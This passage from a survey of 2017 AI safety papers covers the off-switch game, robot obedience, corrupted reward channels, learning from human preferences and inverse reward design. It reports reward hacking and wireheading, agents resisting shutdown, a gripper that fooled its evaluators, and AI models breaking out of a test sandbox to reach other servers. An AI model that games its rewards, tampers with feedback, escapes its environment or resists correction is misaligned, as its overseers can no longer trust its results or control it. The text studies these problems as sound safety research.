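Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about utility, and doubted that it would make an agent correctable. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to be able to correct the agent by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will want to learn, but it will still resist if the programmers try to switch it off to stop it drugging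 people. It is uncertain only about how to satisfy their definition, and learning more about that won't correct the mistake in the definition itself.

The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's objective is whatever the human really wants, and that the robot treats her decision as evidence about that. The theorem shows what follows from such a design, but not how to build it. If the designers misdefined "what the human wants", the robot could satisfy all the mathematics and still have a reason to disable the switch.

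### Obedience and performance

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out what people give up by insisting on obedience. They contrasted an owner who takes over from her self-driving car because it is going too fast in snow with a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The child's case suggests that a robot shouldn't always do as it is told.

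*Should Robots be Obedient?* appeared at the same conference, but in the special track on AI and autonomy, so it is not a main-track paper. The special track had the same submission deadline as the main track and also used double-blind review. Its call invited work on the benefits and potential risks of autonomy. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell had presented a related poster, "Should Robots Have Off Switches?", at a NIPS workshop in December 2016. Krakovna included the poster in her list of highlights.

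The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, whereas Milli and colleagues let the robot learn from orders. In each round, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or another one. An action is worth θᵀφ, the sum of its features φ weighted by θ, how much the human values each feature. As in cooperative IRL, the robot shares her aim but doesn't know θ. She is noisily rational, so she orders better actions more often. Rounds do not affect each other.

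The paper measures **obedience**, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the **autonomy advantage**, the average extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys. Suppose a robot has learned from many orders that tea is worth 1 to its owner and coffee 0. With β = 1, she orders tea 73% of the time and mistakenly orders coffee the other 27%. A robot that always obeys earns 0.73 per round on average. A robot that always brings tea earns 1, so its autonomy advantage is 0.27 and its obedience is 73%.

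Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot in this setting acts on the mean of its belief about θ. On average, it never does worse than an obedient robot, and it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best available. The less rational the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her. These results assume that her weights never change. If the tea drinker begins to prefer coffee, the robot will at first treat her orders for coffee as mistakes.

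They illustrated the theory with simulated humans choosing among ten actions with ten features. The program drew all weights and features from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and set β to 2. The best of the ten actions was worth about 4.7 points on average. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders it had seen most probable, because the ideal calculation requires a lot of computation. Over 100 rounds, its advantage rose towards a maximum of less than 1.6 points, while its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal.

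Another simulation compared β values of 1, 2, 5 and 10 over up to 500 rounds. When the human was more random, the robot could eventually gain more, but it did so more slowly because it learned less about her preferences from each order.

### Wrong models of the human

So far the robot's model of the human has been correct, apart from the weights it still has to learn. But the robot could also misjudge how often she errs. This mistake doesn't change which action the maximum likelihood robot chooses. The probability of each order depends only on the ratio θ/β, so if the robot assumes a β twice too large, it estimates weights twice too large and still ranks the actions in the same order. The mistake can change what the theoretically best robot chooses, because that robot also has a prior belief about how large the weights are. If it wrongly thinks that the human's orders are nearly random, it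 gives them little influence and relies on its prior instead.

Leaving out a feature the human cares about is a more serious error. Milli and colleagues varied the number of features in the robot's model from 1 to 20, while the human always cared about ten. Extra features did little damage, making the robot more obedient but still letting it approach the maximum autonomy advantage. Missing features made it less obedient than it should have been, and it could easily do worse than a robot that simply followed orders, a loss the paper called "the rebellion regret".

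Under the simulation's settings, a robot that considers only one feature, and has learned whether the human likes or dislikes it, chooses actions worth about 1.2 points on average. Her orders are worth more than 3.1, so the robot's regret is at least 1.9 points per round if it acts on its own estimate instead of obeying. More orders won't reduce that regret, because the robot's model can't represent what they reveal about the other features.

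Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few. They thought robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are reliable.

### A test for missing features

A robot can sometimes detect that its model of a person is too simple. Suppose a car offers a passenger three speeds and models her preferences using speed alone. No weight on speed, positive or negative, makes the middle option the best. If her first order is for the middle speed because it is the most comfortable, the car's model can't explain the order, and the car will overrule her. Milli and colleagues call an order that no weights can explain "dominated". They proved that the maximum likelihood robot, with a generous limit on the size of its weights, follows a first order exactly when the order is not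 dominated.

The test relies on this property. The robot starts by obeying a fixed number of orders. For each one, it checks whether its model would have led it to choose the same action if that order had been the first it received. If the share of matches is not close to 1, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. In the simulation, the robot used the first ten orders for the test. It earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and as much when none were.

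The test works best for large omissions. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can look best, so the model fails to explain most orders. With nine features, some set of weights can explain any single choice among ten actions, so the test can't reveal that one feature out of ten is missing. The omission hardly matters in this simulation, because all features are equally important on average. A robot that has learned nine of the weights still scores about 4.5 of a possible 4.7 points. Outside the simulation, the missing feature might be the one the person cares about most.

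The test also depends on how people make mistakes. If someone often gives dominated orders by accident, the robot will take her errors for preferences it has failed to model. It will then keep obeying her, although she is the kind of person it could help most by overruling.

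## August 2017: learning from a corrupted reward signal at IJCAI

In the obedience experiments, the robot learned from a person who sometimes gave the wrong order. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a similar problem, in which an ordinary reinforcement learner observes a reward at every step but can't tell whether it is right. They proved that no agent can solve this problem without assumptions about the errors, then examined two ways to address it, by checking rewards from several places and by choosing at random among good options.

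Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University wrote *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* with Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind. IJCAI published it in the special track on AI and autonomy, along with the paper on obedience, so neither is a main-track paper. The track had 12 papers in three sessions, according to IJCAI. The printed author list omits Hutter, but according to a footnote he should be recognised as fourth author.

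### True and observed rewards

The paper's one real example is a boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers wanted an agent to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the course, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

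The other examples are hypothetical. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. A more intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel, which researchers call wireheading. A cooperative IRL robot misreads a person's behavior in one place and concludes that she likes being there.

Everitt and colleagues described all of these as a **corrupt reward MDP** (CRMDP), written ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩. The states S, actions A and transition probabilities T are those of an ordinary MDP, and R is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward in state s is Ṙ(s). The corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

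R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C returns the true reward unchanged where the sensor works, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent sees only the observed reward R̂, while the designer judges it by its total true reward Ṙ. Repeated visits would average out ordinary noise, but not this error, because the shower gives the same false reading every time.

The definition covers mistakes by designers as well as broken sensors. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) listed cooperative IRL and learning from human preferences among the methods that fit the definition.

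### Why no agent can do well in general

The paper measures performance by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. Its "no free lunch" theorem states that if the agent has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs any world with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function undoes this change before applying the original corruption. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way in both. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher true reward in one means an equally lower true reward in the other.

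Suppose the house robot can either shower or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking. In one possible world these rewards are correct, and in the other the true rewards are reversed. Always showering gives a regret of 0 per step in the first world and 1 in the second, and always baking gives the reverse. Splitting time equally between the two gives a regret of 0.5 per step in both worlds, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

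Everitt and colleagues said the theorem was unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The theorem is useful because it forces researchers to state what they assume about the corruption.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues limited the number of errors rather than their size. They assumed that some states are known to be safe, such as those in the lab where the designers have checked the sensors, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Assuming that every error is small would not help with the paper's examples, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

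They also made the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any of them, and states with a high true reward are common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of at least 0.5.

The paper proves that, under these assumptions, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects can do as badly as one that simply maximises the observed reward. For both, the regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. The first agent's approach is similar to the one in the off-switch game, where the evidence is the human's decision.

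An example with ten states shows why. Their observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the one its prior beliefs favour, say the one with an observed reward of 1. It would observe the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 were really worth 1. Only two states would then be corrupt, and most would still be good, so the assumptions would hold. But the agent would lose 0.9 at every step and never find out, because every further visit would give the same observed reward.

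The theorem shows that, in the worst case, aiming at the true reward does not protect an agent when nothing in its data can expose a false reading. By definition, an agent that maximises expected true reward still does as well as possible on average if its prior beliefs are right.

### Checking a reward from elsewhere

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower breaks the robot's sensor, the robot never gets a reading of the shower's reward from a working sensor. In **decoupled reinforcement learning**, an agent in state s can also receive information about the reward of another state s′. The reading depends on the agent's current state, so the agent can compare readings of s′ taken from different states.

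The paper illustrates this with two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows at most one state gives false readings.

| Agent | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | state 1: 0, state 2: 1 | state 1: 0, state 2: 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | state 1: 0 | state 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The decoupled agent's readings could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out. The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0).

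In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, for example, five observations are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the three correct ones agree. The regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time.

The theorem guarantees that the agent will eventually succeed, but not that it will do so quickly. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has made every observation. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, this gives an upper limit on the expected time of about 76 quadrillion steps. An agent that planned its route would finish far sooner.

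Everitt and colleagues used the condition to compare sources of information about rewards.

| Method | Where the agent can learn a state's reward | Can it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| IRL and cooperative IRL | In states from which that state is a few steps away | Often not |
| Learning values from stories | Wherever it can hear a story about that state | Yes, if stories are widely available |
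| Semi-supervised RL | In the lab, where a person evaluates the state carefully | Yes, if the lab is safe |

The paper's conclusion about cooperative IRL bore on an informal dispute among safety researchers. Some argued that a robot using cooperative IRL would have no incentive to corrupt its data, because it uses the data only to find out what a person wants. The paper gives a counterexample with two states, which we can picture as a bathroom and a kitchen. In the bathroom, the robot always sees the person trying to stay, but half the time they end up in the kitchen. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may want to leave and succeed half the time while the robot misreads her actions. Both explanations fit everything the robot can observe. It can learn nothing in the kitchen, because her actions have no effect there.

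If the robot considers a misreading the less likely explanation, it will keep them both in the bathroom permanently, even if she hates it. The example works only with carefully chosen probabilities, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that cooperative IRL may therefore be less vulnerable than ordinary RL. They recommended combining several sources of information.

The table assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, as sensor faults do. If a person's evaluations are biased in the same way everywhere, asking her again from another location won't correct the bias.

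### Choosing at random among good states

Rich feedback is often hard to provide, but the other remedy, **quantilisation**, needs only ordinary rewards. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the grain-of-truth paper, had proposed it at an AAAI workshop in 2016. In the simple version used here, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

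Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them corrupt. With δ = 0.968, the assumption about good states guarantees at least 32 states on the list. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0.968 per step. Its average reward is at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward could end up in the corrupt state every time and lose almost all the reward available.

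For q corrupt states out of |S|, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

A higher threshold excludes mediocre states but shortens the list, so the agent is more likely to pick the corrupt state. In the example, δ = 0.99 guarantees only ten states on the list and an average reward of about 0.89. At δ = 0.999, the list may contain only the corrupt state, and the guarantee disappears. *Embedded Agency* (2019) called quantilisation risky because raising the threshold can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. It added that a quantilising agent has no special reason to build other agents that quantilise.

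Randomness helps because inflated readings lead an optimiser to choose states such as the lagoon and the shower. If faults were scattered at random, the state with the highest reading would be no more suspect than the others on the list.

It also matters whether an agent randomises over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state with an observed reward of 0.99, and nine actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but no true reward. A learner that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, since most random actions lead there too. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one.

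### Experiments on a grid

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compared quantilising agents with Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses better-looking actions more often without always choosing the best. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

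| Agent | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

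Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. With four goals, the quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned more than 70 times as much true reward. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because an agent that picks the wrong tile stays there.

With four goals, the differences between the thresholds probably mean little. All three thresholds admit the same five tiles, and a random choice among them is worth 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, which is close to all three results. With one goal, an even choice between two tiles should be worth 0.45 at every threshold, yet the agent with δ = 0.8 earned only 0.049. Neither the simple definition nor the paper explains this result. In the proceedings, Everitt and colleagues printed only the four-goal results, which were the most favourable, and referred readers to the longer preprint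 for the others.

The grid also violates the assumption that good states are common, since at least 20 of its 25 tiles are worth only 0.1. The experiments therefore illustrate quantilisation but do not test the bound.

### What the assumptions leave out

An agent can rarely earn a high reward by staying in one state, so the preprint includes a general version of quantilisation that chooses at random among high-scoring policies. These policies must draw their rewards from separate sets of states, because otherwise many of them might collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The guarantee is weak when the agent has to spend much of its time travelling, and Everitt and colleagues called the method unsuitable for practical use.

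The theory also assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a corruption function that never changes. The last assumption fits the shower example better than wireheading. If the agent can break its sensor and later repair it, each state has to include whether the sensor is working, so half of all states are corrupt. With q/|S| = 1/2, the limit on regret rises to 0.91, which guarantees very little. Everitt and colleagues listed corruption that the agent can influence as an open question.

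Three of them returned to the problem of corrupted reward at DeepMind. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks stored the agent's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner was supposed to collect apples, but went straight to the blocks and carried them around. By 2026, AI systems had tried to game the scoring of a real test. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes how two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and reached the solutions on another company's servers.

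Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) adapted decoupling to neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, independently chosen action. Suppose a supervisor gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent sees next. An ordinary learner sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the decoupled agent tampers half the time, the extra points raise its average score for both actions by 5, to 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work.

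In the experiments, the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every answer by the same amount, so it does not cover an agent that could persuade its supervisor to approve of tampering in particular.

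## December 2017: deep reinforcement learning from human preferences at NIPS

Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward might be wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without the environment's reward. These agents learned what to do from people who compared pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. The six researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, presented the work as a poster at NIPS in Long Beach, California.

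Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. For example, it isn't clear how to write a good reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require a hand-written reward, but someone has to demonstrate the task, which is difficult when the robot's body is nothing like a person's. A person could instead score everything the agent does, but this would take more than 900 hours of watching for the paper's Atari agents, which trained for 50 million steps at 15 steps per second of play.

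### Three processes

The method uses two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is a reward model, r̂, which predicts a reward from what the agent observes and does. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system takes two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The system discards the pairs she can't judge.
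3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to her answers, and the policy goes on training with the updated model.

As the agent improves, the clips show new behaviour, and the person's answers about it change the reward while the policy is still learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards.

### From comparisons to rewards

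Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards r̂(o, a) over all the observations o and actions a in the first clip, σ¹, and let R₂ be the same sum for the second clip, σ². The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the **Bradley–Terry model**, published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The formula also describes the noisily rational human in the off-switch game, with β = 1 and U = R₁ − R₂.

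Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ ( μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹] )

Here μ records the answer. If she chose the first clip, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the left clip and 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 for the right one. The totals are 1 and 0, so the left clip's predicted probability of being preferred is e/(e + 1), or 73%. If the person picks the left clip, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.31. If they pick the right clip, it is −log 0.269 = 1.31.

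The gap between the prediction and the answer determines how far the rewards move. If she picks the clip on the right, the gap is 0.731. With a step size of 0.1 and each predicted reward treated as a separate number, every reward in the left clip falls by 0.073 and every reward in the right clip rises by 0.073. The probability for the left clip then drops from 73% to 64%. If she instead picks the left clip, as expected, the probability rises only to 76%. In the real system, training changes the weights of a network, so the rewards for similar-looking moments move too.

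One comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip the person liked, so the model has to infer that from many comparisons. The comparisons also don't fix a zero point for the rewards, because when the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which clip the model predicts the person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

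### Human errors and the choice of questions

Under the plain formula, a person almost never picks a much worse clip. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P̂ + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%.

If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss under the plain formula is 10, and the answer changes the rewards about as much as any single answer can. With the allowance, the loss is 3 and the answer has almost no effect on the rewards, more than a thousand times less than under the plain formula.

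The allowance covers only random mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, warned that a model that leaves out people's systematic biases may infer the wrong preferences. Evans and colleagues had raised the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods that treat all mistakes as noise.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalised predictions as the reward. They also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions varied most. For example, if the models give the left clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, the variance is 0.107 and the pair is a good candidate. If all three give 0.5,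 they rate the clips as about equally good, so the variance is zero and the system favours other pairs.

Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation and found that it made learning worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that it did not improve on choosing clips at random. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, also switched to random choice, and its notes suggest that the rule may pick too many strange clips and too few common ones. Ideally, the system would ask the question whose answer is most useful, but the 2017 paper left that to future work. *CRED* (2026) describes methods that choose the pair of clips expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

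### Simulated robots

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They compared agents trained on human answers, on "synthetic" answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself, as in ordinary RL.

They also removed clues that could have revealed the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. A simulated robot's episode normally ends when it falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling matters. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

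Most of the human answers came from contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. They took three to five seconds per answer.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 synthetic or human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary RL, although their training was less stable. A quarter of the comparisons came from the start of training, when the policy was still random. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this may be because the learned reward was better "shaped", meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success,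 which makes learning easier.

A four-legged robot called Ant learned clearly better from human answers than from synthetic ones. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first, which worked better than the true reward's bonus for staying upright. But small differences between human and synthetic answers mean little, because each human result is a single run while the others are averages of five, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks.

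### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. The agents saw only the screen, and people gave 5,500 answers per game. The table compares agents trained on synthetic answers with agents trained by ordinary RL on the true score.

| Game | Result with synthetic answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close to RL, with only 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close to RL in the end, but slower |
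| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal to RL, but much better than at the start |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was for RL itself |

Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues attributed the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the answers on a narrow range of situations.

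The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained with human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. That is harsher than the paper, which reports a Breakout score of 20, or 50 with enough synthetic answers.

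In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human answers outperformed one trained with ordinary RL. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes a car, so it seldom learns that overtaking earns points. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent was only catching up to other cars, which gave it feedback to learn from before it could overtake.

In their follow-up on nine games, Ibarz and colleagues found that human answers worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and such help could leave it repeating useless behaviour.

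People judged a tiny share of what the agents did. In the Atari experiments, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. This fits the "less than 1%" in the printed paper better than the "about 0.1%" in the abstract on the conference's website. In the preprint, the authors estimated that one Atari agent cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, they expected diminishing returns from reducing the number of comparisons further.

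### A backflip in an hour

The method is mainly meant to teach tasks for which nobody has a reward function. The best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip.

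With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the scenery confused it. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, so these cases don't show that a novice could have taught them. They had no true reward to measure against, so they judged the results from videos.

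The GitHub reproduction repeated the Enduro result in about two and a half hours, using a version of the game without weather changes. According to its notes, the reward model may not have generalised much. By the end, the person had compared clips from nearly every position a car could have on the track, so the network may largely have memorised which positions she liked.

OpenAI also described a case in which the method taught a robot the wrong behavior. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the observed reward was corrupt, because the evaluators approved of something they didn't want. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced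 the error.

### When the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using synthetic answers. In the most important test for safety, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

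As the agent learns, it meets different situations. An agent new to Pong misses many balls and rarely scores, so the reward model can learn from early clips that missing is bad but little about winning a point. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model overestimates the reward for any situation, training pushes the policy toward it.

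A better reward model does not necessarily prevent this. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than agents that learned alongside their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapsed. An annotator who keeps giving feedback can mark such behaviour down as soon as it becomes common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped. This works only if the annotator notices the problem, and the gripper's evaluators could not notice it without the added lines.

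Other tests varied the form of the questions. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Single frames were much less informative than clips on the robotics tasks, so an agent trained on them would have needed many more comparisons. Clips shorter than one or two seconds saved little time, because people still had to work out what was happening.

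### Earlier work on learning from preferences

Nearly every part of the method had a precedent. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an agent demonstrate one complete attempt at a time, which an expert ranked against the best so far. The agent used the rankings to learn a utility function, a weighted sum of how much time it spent in each kind of situation. In experiments that used a formula in place of a human expert, about 15 rankings were enough to match an inverse reinforcement learning method on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug.

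In the same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used pairs of short clips and chose some of its questions by disagreement. They tested the method on four small control problems, also with a simulated expert. On the hill-climbing problem, their best selection method needed 50 questions to reach a level that took more than 500 random ones.

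The closest precedent is *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016). Its algorithm repeatedly estimates the reward from preferences, improves the policy, collects new attempts, and obtains new preferences. The estimated reward is a weighted sum of features. In the experiments, the preferences came from the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues replaced these weighted sums with deep networks that learned from raw images, and tested the method with real people with no expertise. Because they showed clips of a second or two instead of whole attempts, they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time. They described their main contribution as scaling up an existing approach. One reviewer called this "rather incremental" in the NIPS reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from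 Human Preferences* (2017).

### Experiments in place of theorems

The papers on interruption, cooperative IRL and the off switch prove theorems about idealised agents. Christiano and colleagues relied on experiments instead. Their method worked on many of the tasks they tried with the deep RL systems of 2017, but they proved nothing about advanced agents or about their own algorithm.

The preprint describes the method as a special case of cooperative IRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences, but the method leaves out much of what makes cooperative IRL interesting. The contractors judged each clip on its merits, without trying to teach strategically. The policy maximises the average prediction of the three reward models as if that average were correct, and disagreement between the models affects only which clips the person sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that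 acting on the average is best once a robot has nothing more to learn, but here the system is still learning from the person's answers.

For the same reason, the off-switch result does not apply to Christiano's agents. They treat the predicted reward as given, so they lack the uncertainty that gave the robot in that game a reason to accept being switched off. But the method could already be used on existing systems, and in 2020 *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, applied it to language models.

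## December 2017: three further safety papers at NIPS

Christiano and colleagues did not use a hand-written reward function. Three other papers in the same main track addressed problems that earlier safety papers had left open. One was about how a robot should treat a reward function that its designer may have left incomplete. Another was about how many times a machine has to be corrected before it knows what one person wants in every task, and the third was about how people can interrupt several robots that learn side by side.

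### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot could use the reward function itself to derive its uncertainty about what the human wanted. Orseau and Armstrong had assumed that the reward function was correct, while the off-switch game had assumed an uncertain robot without saying where its uncertainty came from. NIPS lists *Inverse Reward Design* among that year's few oral presentations.

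In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt along the way, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise, and drives in. The abstract on the conference's website gives a more ordinary example, in which a reward designed for clean roads makes a car drive too fast on snowy ones.

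Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that Alice wrote, the **proxy reward**, as evidence about the reward she intended. She chose it because it led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. The robot can therefore learn from it about grass, which was in those places, but not about lava, which wasn't. The paper compares this to conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

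To state this exactly, let φ(ξ) be the feature totals along a path ξ, as in the cooperative IRL experiment, so that the path is worth wᵀφ(ξ) under the weights w. Let w̃ be the proxy weights, w* the intended ones and M̃ the training environment. Finally, let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that pursues the proxy in M̃. The designer is fallible but tends to choose well:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

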